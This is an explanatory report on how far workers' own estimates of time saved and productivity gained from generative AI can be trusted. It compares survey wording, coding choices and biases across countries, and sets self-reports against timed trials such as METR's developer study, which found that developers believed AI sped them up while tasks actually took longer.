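# How far workers' own reports of AI productivity gains can be trusted, across countries

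## What do workers say AI does for them, and how could anyone check?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes text, computer code or other material on request. Since 2024, pollsters, universities and central banks have asked workers in many countries whether they use it in their jobs and how much time it saves them. Economists use the answers to estimate what AI adds to national productivity, partly because a survey takes weeks and can cover every occupation, which no experiment does.

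Workers report productivity gains from AI much more often than executives do. In February 2026, the polling firm Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 65% of those whose organisations had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency, while fewer than one in ten reported harm. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks results over time, gives the same 65% for May. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia around the turn of the year, and 89% saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

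Some of this conflict arises because Gallup asked people about their own work, while the executives answered about their firm's sales per employee. That can't explain all of it, though, because Yotzov and colleagues also put the executives' question to about 3,000 US employees, who were still more optimistic than the executives about the past three years.

### Time saved, output per hour and value

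Productivity here means labour productivity, which is output divided by the hours worked to produce it. Economists use it to compare countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that output per hour rose by 88% in the US and 30% in the euro area between 1995 and 2025, or roughly 2.1% and 0.9% a year.

Time saved on a task can differ greatly from a gain in productivity. In an invented example, an analyst writes eight reports in a 40-hour week, spending five hours on each, including two on drafting. An AI tool cuts the drafting to one hour, so each report now takes four hours and she has eight hours a week to spare. Clients pay $1,000 for each of her usual eight reports but would pay $250 for any extra one, because the extra ones matter less.

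| What she does with the spare hours | Reports | Hours worked | Reports per hour | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, so no spare hours | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | $200 |
| Goes home early | 8 | 32 | 0.25 | $250 |
| Stays and takes it easier | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | $200 |
| Writes two extra reports | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | $212.50 |

AI halves the worker's drafting time whether she goes home early, takes it easier or writes more. If she goes home early, her output per hour and value per hour both rise by 25%. If she takes it easier, neither changes. If she writes more, output per hour rises by 25% and value per hour by about 6%. Sales per employee are $8,000 a week whether she goes home early or takes it easier, so in either case her employer could truthfully report no effect while she truthfully reports a large one.

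*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, raises the serious possibility that workers who finish sooner with AI, without their employer's knowledge, take the saved time as leisure on the job. This would benefit the workers but leave productivity unchanged.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked mainly how much more value they created with AI, because gains in speed and value can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have been slow, so the speed-up looks enormous, but the dashboard may add little value, since the researcher might well not have bothered to build it without AI.

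Workers seem to notice AI's effects mostly in particular tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

### The week nobody observed

A self-report is a worker's own statement of how much AI changes their speed, output or hours. Researchers often measure this with a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened otherwise. In November 2024, St. Louis Fed economists reminded AI users how many hours they had worked the week before, then asked them to imagine the same week without generative AI and say how many additional hours they would have needed "to complete the same amount of work". Users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The aggregate time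 saving, which counts non-users as saving nothing, was 1.4% of all work hours in the country. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the aggregate saving at 2.2% for the second quarter of 2026.

The U.S. Census Bureau asked much the same question in March 2026 (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). Of those who had used AI at work in the past week, 31% said they would have needed one or two more hours without it, 10% said it had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. In its headline, the Bureau wrote that the 31% completed "tasks" one to two hours faster, but the question was about finishing their work as a whole.

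Workers who report how much time AI saves them are comparing their actual week with an imagined week without AI. They have to recall which tasks they used AI for, guess how long each would have taken by hand, and subtract the time they spent prompting and checking. Someone who has drafted with AI for two years may barely remember drafting without it. Workers also never find out how long the work would have taken without AI, so they can't correct their guesses. The FRED Blog, where the St. Louis Fed discusses its data, acknowledges that such measurements are "inherently approximate".

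Even a careful respondent has to decide what the question means. If the analyst went home early, she should answer that she saved eight hours. If she wrote the two extra reports, she should answer ten, since writing ten reports by hand would have taken 50 hours instead of 40. If she worked at an easier pace, the right answer is zero, because writing eight reports by hand would also have taken 40 hours. Even then, she seems more likely to think of the time saved on drafting and say eight.

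### Four ways to check

No one can observe how an AI user's week would have gone without AI, but researchers can estimate this for a group by randomly choosing which workers get AI, or which tasks it can be used for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups end up similar in skill, motivation and type of work, so researchers can use the group without AI to estimate how the other group would have done without it.

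Comparisons without random assignment are hard to interpret. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026, 45% of AI users who used it for one or two purposes reported a productivity gain, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Using AI for more purposes may bring more gain, but Kemp warns that people who see more value in AI may look for more uses, and that some jobs offer more opportunities to use it.

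The most direct way to check workers' reports is to time their work. Researchers have people do some tasks with AI and others without, ideally assigned at random, and compare the times. This only covers tasks that people will agree to do without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the software developers in its timed trials had said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the measured gain is probably too low.

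A field experiment uses random assignment in real jobs, where researchers can follow what people produce over weeks or months. Timed trials on people's real work are also field experiments, so the two checks overlap. Yotzov and colleagues cite such experiments with programmers and consultants. Each one covers a few kinds of worker at organisations willing to take part, using tools that may be out of date by the time the results appear, and researchers can learn little from it about a nurse or a warehouse manager in another country.

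Usage logs are an AI service's records of who used it, when and for what. Researchers can use them to correct workers' mistaken recollections of how often they used the tool. The logs cannot show how long the same task would have taken by hand, or what happened after the worker closed the window.

The remaining check is company and national statistics, but these reflect interest rates, energy prices and everything else in the economy as well as AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues found that industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by similar margins in Europe and the US, but they do not establish that AI was the cause. The expected effect is also small. Even if every hour of that 2.2% aggregate time saving had become output, the total gain would about match one ordinary year of US productivity growth, and it would have been spread over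 several years.

Revenue figures may also lag behind productivity gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. The revenue change minus the employment change implied a productivity gain of 0.6% for 2025, which was lower than the executives' direct answers. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to delayed revenue and to quality improvements that sales do not yet reflect. But the executives' answers are also self-reports, and they may overrate AI just as workers may.

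### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A worker who saved two hours may report one, or four. If these errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth, they are random, and averaging many answers reduces them. The typical error of an average is the spread of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If the spread (standard deviation) is three hours, the average of 900 answers is typically off by 3/√900, or 0.1 of an hour, and the average of 90,000 by 0.01. This is why large polls are precise. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* reports a margin of error of ±0.9% for Gallup's poll of 23,717 employees.

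Bias pushes answers in one direction. If every respondent adds half an hour out of enthusiasm, the average is half an hour too high whether 900 or 90,000 people answer, and the larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Gallup warns in its notes on method that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce error or bias on top of sampling error, and the ±0.9 margin doesn't include these.

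Random errors can also bias the results. Bick, Blandin and Deming sort answers into brackets that run from less than one additional hour to more than four, with no bracket for workers whom AI slowed down, so mistakes by people near zero can mostly only raise the estimate. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, found that the 9% of workers who claim to save eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. If that group exaggerates, the national figure is wrong even if everyone else answers honestly.

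Comparing countries makes it necessary to split bias in two:

reported saving = true saving + shared bias + country's own bias + random error

Suppose workers truly save 2.0 hours a week in country A and 1.5 in country B. If people in both overstate by an hour, the survey gives 3.0 and 2.5, and A still leads by half an hour because the shared bias cancels out. If people in both overstate by 50%, the gap widens to 0.75 hours, and A still leads. But if workers in A overstate by 0.2 hours and workers in B by 0.9, the survey gives 2.2 and 2.4, and B comes out ahead. Only bias that differs between countries can change their ranking. Shared bias is still a problem for a forecaster who needs the level for a growth estimate, because it carries into the forecast.

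Even if AI users in two countries overstate their time savings by the same amount, a comparison of the countries' aggregate savings can still be wrong, because the overstatement adds more to the aggregate where more workers use AI. Suppose half of country A's workers use AI and save 2% of their hours, while a fifth of country B's workers use it and save 6%. The true aggregate savings are 1.0% in A and 1.2% in B. If users in both countries overstate their savings by two percentage points, the figures become 2.0% and 1.6%, and A wrongly appears to be ahead.

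## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Published estimates of the time AI saves range from about ten minutes to two hours a day, and they are based on different questions and averaged over different groups. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a saving of 40 to 60 minutes a day for people whose employers pay for ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes. *Working Through Change* (2024), a survey report by the staffing company The Adecco Group, gives an average of an hour a day. In the seven-country survey by Bick and colleagues, US workers saved 2.3% of their hours, or about 11 minutes in an eight-hour day. The table adds the surveys by the U.S. Census Bureau and by Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University.

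| Survey | Sample and date | Sponsor | What workers estimated | Base | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, published December 2025 | Maker of ChatGPT | Time saved per day of use | ChatGPT Enterprise users | 40–60 minutes a day |
| The Adecco Group | 35,000 workers in 27 countries, July–August 2024 | Staffing company | Time saved per day | Workers who use AI | 1 hour a day |
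| Bick and colleagues | 7,721 US workers (55,415 in all seven countries), May–June 2025 and January–February 2026 | Academic and central bank economists | Extra hours needed last week without AI | All workers | 2.3% of US work hours |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US workers, March 2026 | US government | Extra hours needed last week without AI | Workers who used AI that week | 31% saved one to two hours |
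| Lazer and colleagues | 20,275 US workers, June–August 2026 | Northeastern University | Hours saved per week | All workers | 33% save an hour or more, 9% save eight or more |

### Which days and which workers

Bick and colleagues' 2.3% is an average across all US workers, counting the 63% who had not used AI that week as saving nothing. In the same survey answers, the 37% who had used it reported saving 6.1% of their hours, or 2.4 hours in a 40-hour week.

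OpenAI's figure of 40 to 60 minutes a day covers only the days on which people used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues' AI users saved an average of 1.92 hours a week across all seven countries. That is 58 minutes per active day for someone who uses AI two days a week and 38 minutes for someone who uses it three days, so the two surveys may be consistent. But if OpenAI's customers use ChatGPT five days a week, their savings come to between 3.3 and 5 hours a week, around twice what Bick and colleagues found. In the Census Bureau's survey, only about a third of people who had used AI at work in the past week had used it every day, though workers at companies that pay for ChatGPT probably use it more often.

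Researchers also count AI users differently. Lazer and colleagues include anyone who uses AI for work at least monthly, which is 45% of workers, and leave out another 10% who tried it only once or twice. The Census Bureau counted everyone who used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks and got 55%, but 30% of those people hadn't used it in the past week. Excluding them lowers the share to 38.5%, close to the 37.1% that Bick and colleagues found and the 39.2% that The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives for the second quarter of 2026. The Census Bureau defined AI more broadly than the other two, with voice recognition among its examples, so how recently people used AI seems to matter more here than how AI is defined.

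An average over users also hides how unevenly people use AI. In Adecco's 2024 survey, workers who used AI reported saving an average of one hour a day (Outsourcing Today, *Adecco*, 2024). The sector averages listed in HCAMag's *'One hour': New report reveals time saved by using AI* range only from 52 minutes a day in aerospace and defence to 75 in energy and utilities. Lazer and colleagues counted all workers and found much bigger differences between sectors, with 74% of those in information and technology saying AI saved them at least an hour a week, against 20% in hospitality.

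Journalists often drop or change the period a time saving covers or what it is averaged over. OpenAI reported savings of 40 to 60 minutes per active day, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) presented as a plain daily average. CBS News reported that 15% of AI users in the Census Bureau's survey had cut their workloads by three hours "per task", but the Bureau had asked about the whole week, and those users had saved three to four hours in total. On the CBS reading, someone who used AI for five tasks would have saved 15 hours.

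The Adecco Group's *AI adoption surges* (2025), which draws on 37,500 workers in 31 countries, reports that workers say AI saves them an average of two hours a day, or a quarter of an eight-hour day. That is double Adecco's average from a year earlier. Better tools may account for some of the increase, and the mix of countries also changed. Adecco warned that workers' perceptions were at odds with what many organisations were experiencing.

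### What comes before the question

Even the order of the questions can change the result. In August 2025, the economists who run the US survey randomly split respondents into two groups. They asked the first group whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said yes whether they used it. They asked the second group directly whether they used it, and offered "not heard of it" only as a reason for not using it. More people in the second group said they had heard of generative AI, and more said they used it. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people in the first group denied having heard of it because they guessed this would spare them further questions.

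They found much the same in early 2026, and gave extra weight to users who had answered the two-step version. They applied the same correction to their 2025 survey, in which everyone had answered that version. The correction matters for time savings because a user who says they don't use AI is counted as saving no time.

Examples have a similar effect in surveys of firms. In the winter of 2023–24, 5.0% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The share was 8.8% when the Bureau listed 18 kinds of AI to choose from, but the Bureau had also extended the period it asked about from two weeks to six months, which would raise the share by itself.

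In Kemp's November report, Gallup instead asks whether particular activities, such as searching and writing, take more or less time than before. This is easier for workers to answer because they don't have to add anything up, but economists can't convert the answers into a total number of hours.

### Turning answers into hours

Bick and colleagues used the St. Louis Fed's question about how many additional hours last week's work would have taken without AI. Respondents could choose less than 1 hour, 1, 2, 3, 4 or more than 4 hours. Bick and colleagues counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five.

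It is possible to rebuild their average roughly from the shares they published:

| Answer | Share of AI users | Hours counted | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 21% | 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 or 3 hours | 40% | 2 or 3 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 4 hours or more | 17% | 4 or 5 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| All AI users | 100% | | 1.69 to 2.26 |

Using the middle of each range gives 1.98 hours, and the reported average is 1.92.

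Counting the 22% in the bottom band as saving half an hour each would add only 0.11 hours to the average, and even that is too much, because some of them saved nothing. The Census Bureau had separate answers for people who had saved nothing or lost time, and a further 25% said they had saved less than an hour. Coding the Bureau's answers in the same way, with "one to two hours" as 1.5 and "three to four" as 3.5, gives an average of about 1.7 hours. So two surveys that asked nearly the same question with different answer options gave fairly similar averages.

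But both have a top band that starts just above four hours, and how that band is treated matters a lot. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, the 9% of workers who save eight or more hours a week make up a fifth of AI users. In Bick and colleagues' survey, only 17% of users chose four hours or more, and someone who had saved 12 hours would have counted as saving five. The next table varies only the average time saved by that 17% and keeps the other answers at the middle of their ranges.

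| Average saving in the top band | Average for all AI users | Top band's share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours (close to the published coding) | 2.0 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 2.6 hours | 53% |
| 10 hours | 2.9 hours | 58% |
| 12 hours | 3.3 hours | 63% |

Lazer and colleagues found that their top group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. To match this, Bick and colleagues' top band would have to save a little over seven hours on average. If that band averaged eight hours, the average for all users would rise by about 30%. If US answers are spread in the same way as those in the seven countries together, the aggregate time saving in the US would then rise from 2.3% to about 3.0% of work hours, or to 3.8% if the top band averaged 12 hours.

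Lazer and colleagues' survey is later, covers only the US, and counts people who use AI once a month, so the two distributions needn't match. A ceiling also helps because people who claim to save a full working day every week may be the ones exaggerating most, and without it a few of them could move the national average. Bick and colleagues call their coding conservative because it gives something close to the smallest time savings consistent with the answers.

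A fixed ceiling is more of a problem for measuring change over time. According to The FRED Blog, the share of US workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the aggregate time saving rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours. That works out to about 5.6% of hours per user in both quarters, although AI tools improved a lot in between. The newer users may have jobs that offer less for AI to do. But the ceiling could also explain the lack of change, since a worker who saved six hours in 2024 and 12 in 2026 would count as saving five both times. In the US survey of November 2024, St. Louis Fed economists found that 20.5% of users already saved four hours or more. Bick and colleagues put that share at 29% among people who use AI every working day.

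### Speed and value

In its 2026 survey, METR asked technical workers to give their gains as multipliers, where 2x means twice as much, with no upper limit. The median answer was 3x for speed, but between 1.4x and 2x for the value of their work.

A 3x gain is far larger than those in the other surveys. Someone who did everything three times as fast in a 40-hour week would have needed 120 hours without AI, so she would have saved 80. The average user in Bick and colleagues' survey saved 5.8% of her hours, a multiplier of about 1.06x. METR surveyed mostly engineers, researchers and academics, and half of its respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Their gains should be much larger than the average office worker's, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

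Part of the explanation is that people take on some work, like the dashboard in METR's example, only because AI makes it quick. In another of METR's examples, an academic uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends 10% of her week on the website and AI doesn't help with the other 90%, her speed multiplier is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. But if the website is worth only as much to her as the four hours of usual work it replaced, the value of her week hasn't changed.

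A question about speed therefore has two reasonable answers, depending on which tasks the worker has in mind. She can say how much faster AI makes the tasks she would have done anyway, or how much faster it makes the tasks she actually did. The second number is bigger because it includes tasks she took on only because AI made them quick. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees answer the second way in company surveys and so overestimate their productivity. Bick and colleagues also point workers towards the tasks they actually did, since they ask about the same amount of work.

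METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR technical staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code in January 2026. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper bound and the true productivity gain as substantially lower.

Questions about value avoid this problem but are harder to answer. METR tried three. One asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The answers about months and fractions should match, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between them. It also expected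 the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because people lose time when they split work between them, but this did not clearly happen. The median gain in value ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the question.

Many respondents also had trouble with simpler numbers. METR flagged answers that looked inconsistent or impossible, and only about a third of respondents had no flags. The most common problem by far was shares of working time that added up to 150% or more, even at the low end of each range. METR removed only the ten worst of 359 cases, and it notes that the median for speed is sensitive to how strictly it filters.

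METR also reviewed the seven responses that claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could look at published work for two of them and was confident that both people had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of the tools. A fifth person did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two. Seven cases are very few, and METR admits that this kind of review leaves a lot of room for bias, but the results give some support for capping the highest answers.

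When asked how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for that month, the median respondent said 29%. METR considers this broadly consistent with the gains people reported but calls the evidence weak. It had to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Employers also get most of the benefit of faster work, so the amount a worker would give up may be a poor measure of what the tools are worth.

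In response to a single wording, the same people reported a median gain of 1.3x for March 2025 (from memory) and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The trend is probably more informative than the levels, because if people overstate their gains by a constant proportion, the growth rate is unchanged. But they gave all three figures in one sitting, and someone who believes that AI is improving quickly may remember last year's gain as smaller than it was.

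METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They know that developers in METR's 2025 timed trial overestimated how much AI had sped them up, and METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made its employees' answers more accurate. If so, the other respondents' answers are probably too high. But METR also thinks its staff may have overcorrected. Or their work may differ from other people's, or leave them less room to switch to the tasks where AI adds most value. All of these explanations predict low answers, so the survey can't distinguish between them. That would require measuring how much METR's staff get done with and without AI.

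## What happens when people's estimates are checked against a clock?

METR made this kind of measurement in early 2025, on open-source programmers rather than its own staff. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

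### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take them with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers listed the tasks first, AI had little influence on which ones they took on. That influence makes the answers about speed in METR's 2026 survey hard to interpret.

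The developers recorded their screens and logged the time they actively spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, METR asked them how much AI had decreased or increased the time their tasks took, and their average answer was a 20% decrease. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The perception gap, the difference between the gain people believe AI gave them and the measured gain, was 39 percentage points.

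The raw averages were even further apart. Tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the coin had happened to give AI slightly bigger tasks, which the developers had expected to take 116 minutes by hand, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. β then compares tasks that the developers expected to be equally long. The change in time is e^β − 1, and a β of about 0.17 gives the 19%.

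The developers in METR's study logged their own hours, so the time data were partly self-reported. But Becker and colleagues checked the logs against screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, AI increased working time by 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the logs. The developers evidently knew how long they had worked. They went wrong in comparing that with how long the work would have taken without AI, and survey respondents must make the same comparison when they answer a counterfactual question.

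The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code that Cursor generated. The slowdown tended to be greater on tasks where they rated themselves expert, so AI might have been more helpful to people who knew their projects less well. METR's later trial, with tools from the second half of 2025, suggested a speed-up of uncertain size.

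The trial gives stronger evidence that developers overestimated their speed-up than that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown extends down to 2%, which is close to no effect, but even then developers who believed they had saved 20% would have been wrong by 22 points. In a post on how it publicised the trial, METR (2025) says it considered a headline about the overestimate, partly because of this stronger evidence. It also expects the overestimate to carry over to more settings than the 19% slowdown. It kept the slowdown in the headline because it was confident in the measurement and thought readers should see it.

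After weeks of working with and without AI, the developers lowered their estimate of the time it saved from 24% to 20%, but their tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. METR also described the study to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. All these estimates were reasonable, since earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56% on artificial coding tasks. But the developers' later estimate still seems to have depended more on what they had heard and expected than on what had happened.

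The participants could still tell in advance which tasks would take longer (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match) and roughly where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to cut the time by a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the expected gain shrank. If other workers are like this, surveys may be better at showing where AI helps most than how much it helps. However, the study had only sixteen participants, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading much into subgroups of their data.

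People can also misremember simpler facts than time saved, such as how long they have used a tool. In the trial, the only developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including them reduces the speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours to roughly zero.

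### The speed-up illusion on small tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested far more people on far smaller tasks. They ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 US adults. They wrote 24 tasks that people can do unaided in under five minutes. Some are trivial, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Others take a bit longer, such as summarising a 200-word article or writing a five-sentence review of a water bottle. Participants who used AI had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same page.

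In the second study, 600 people read the tasks and predicted how long each would take them, alone and with the chatbot. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, and a random draw decided whether they worked alone or had to use the chatbot. A hidden timer recorded how long they took. Yu and colleagues threw out wrong and careless answers, so the comparison covers only work of acceptable quality.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Measured | Error |
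|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds | 5.3 seconds too long |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 42.9 seconds too short |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 48.2 seconds too much |

Yu and colleagues define a speed-up illusion as a case where

predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI

People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, which is small enough that it could be chance. Nearly all of the error came from underestimating how long they would take with AI, which accounted for 43 of the 48 seconds. Their predictions of how long they would take alone were about right.

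Participants seem to have overlooked the time it takes to use the chatbot. They spent 48.7 seconds on average writing prompts and 37.6 seconds reading and dealing with the replies. On the easy tasks, where there is little to write, AI made people ten seconds slower (70.2 seconds against 60.2). It did help with longer pieces of text, saving 89 seconds on the five-sentence review and 81 on editing a long passage. A better model than GPT-4o might write clearer replies, but it couldn't do much about the time people spend typing.

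The error seems to be particular to AI. Yu and colleagues asked some of the predictors to imagine help from another participant, described as highly intelligent, and these predictors expected it to save only about 11 seconds.

A little practice with AI strengthened the illusion that it saves time. In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, against 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than people who didn't. But the study measured this belief on a seven-point agreement scale, and some participants carried on with the chatbot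 because they already had it open. It also tested people after only a few minutes of use, so it can't show how two years of daily use would affect their judgement.

Yu and colleagues' first study found that people underestimated how often they would use AI, an error that could make survey totals too low. The 498 people who were free to use the chatbot used it on 47% of tasks, whereas the predictors had said they would choose AI for 33%. Almost none of the predictors said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people with the chatbot did. If workers forget such small uses as easily as the predictors overlooked them, some AI users will tell a survey that they don't use it. However, the chat window was right under the answer box, which made it unusually tempting to use.

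In a related paper by the same team, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 401 people made predictions and 836 did the tasks. The predictors expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it made no reliable difference overall. Again people judged their unaided time well, to within three seconds, but underestimated their time with AI by almost a minute.

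The two papers appear to use separate data, since the groups differ in size and some of the tasks differ. Participants in the smaller study had to name ten Olympic medallists instead of five, and one of their tasks was a logic problem. Unlike those in the larger study, they spent about as long reading replies as writing prompts. Neither paper mentions the other, but the university approved both under the same ethics protocol, and the team recruited for both through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so some people may have taken part in both. Because the same researchers repeated the experiment with the same chatbot, the smaller study adds less than an independent replication would.

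### Does less effort feel like less time?

In the smaller study, Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake a saving in effort for a saving in time. A task can take just as long with AI but feel easy, because the user only has to write a prompt and wait. After each task, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on how demanding it had felt, and AI lowered the average score by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. AI clearly reduced effort on 15 of the 24 tasks but clearly saved time on only three.

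Some of METR's developers described something similar. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that this was only because the developers misjudged their speed, and suggest that they got something else of value from it. But another developer noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues list reduced effort among the explanations with unclear evidence.

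*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites two older studies of programmers that fit this pattern. In one, GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, did not necessarily make people faster, yet many preferred to work with it because it gave them useful starting points. In the other, how often developers accepted the assistant's suggestions best predicted how productive they said they were. People notice the small success of accepting a suggestion but not the minutes they spent checking it.

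However, the people who made the predictions in Yu and colleagues' studies had not done the tasks, so their error can't have come from how the tasks felt. It could come from memories of using AI for other things, but in the smaller study people who used AI more often did not make bigger errors. Yu and colleagues also suggest that people may find it hard to picture themselves working with AI and so leave out some of the steps.

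The larger study also casts doubt on the idea that people infer time from effort, since they would then make the same mistake about both. Participants predicted the effort of working with AI almost exactly (1.76 points against 1.74) but overestimated the effort of working alone (2.66 against 2.36). With time, they were more accurate about working alone than about working with AI. Yu and colleagues conclude that different psychological processes cause the two errors.

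Workers don't always confuse a tool they like with one that saves time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so satisfaction accounts for about 12% of the variation in reported time saved. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving 30 minutes a week. Satisfaction isn't the same as ease, but if pleasant work reliably felt fast, the two answers should agree more closely.

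A proper test would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, ask them afterwards how long the task took and how hard it was, and compare their answers with the measured time. Neither of Yu and colleagues' papers does that. The effort explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it yet.

### Who else has timed workers and asked them?

Very few researchers have both timed people and asked them how much time AI saved. In the write-up of its 2026 survey, METR says it knows of only one study that collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure, its own 2025 trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on writing software with AI, treats that trial as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers.

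A trial from September 2026 comes close to checking workers' estimates against a clock, as it recorded both how long tasks took and how easy participants found them. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) timed 50 designers and 50 product managers on three changes to a social media app, such as turning its light colour scheme into a dark one. Half of the participants could use Figma Make, a tool that generates designs from written instructions. The researchers work for Figma, the design software company that makes the tool, but moderators from an outside research firm stopped the clock once the design matched a reference picture. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with the AI tool took about 20% less time and rated the tasks 16% easier. Most of the gain went to the product managers, and the designers' overall saving was not statistically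 significant.

Ease and speed improved together in this case, so a worker who judged speed by ease would have got the direction right. But Stewart and colleagues asked how easy each task was, not how much time people thought the AI had saved, so the trial can't show whether people would have overstated the time saved. Figma also has an obvious interest in the result. The 20% covers only people who finished, so it could be off if the tool changed who finished.

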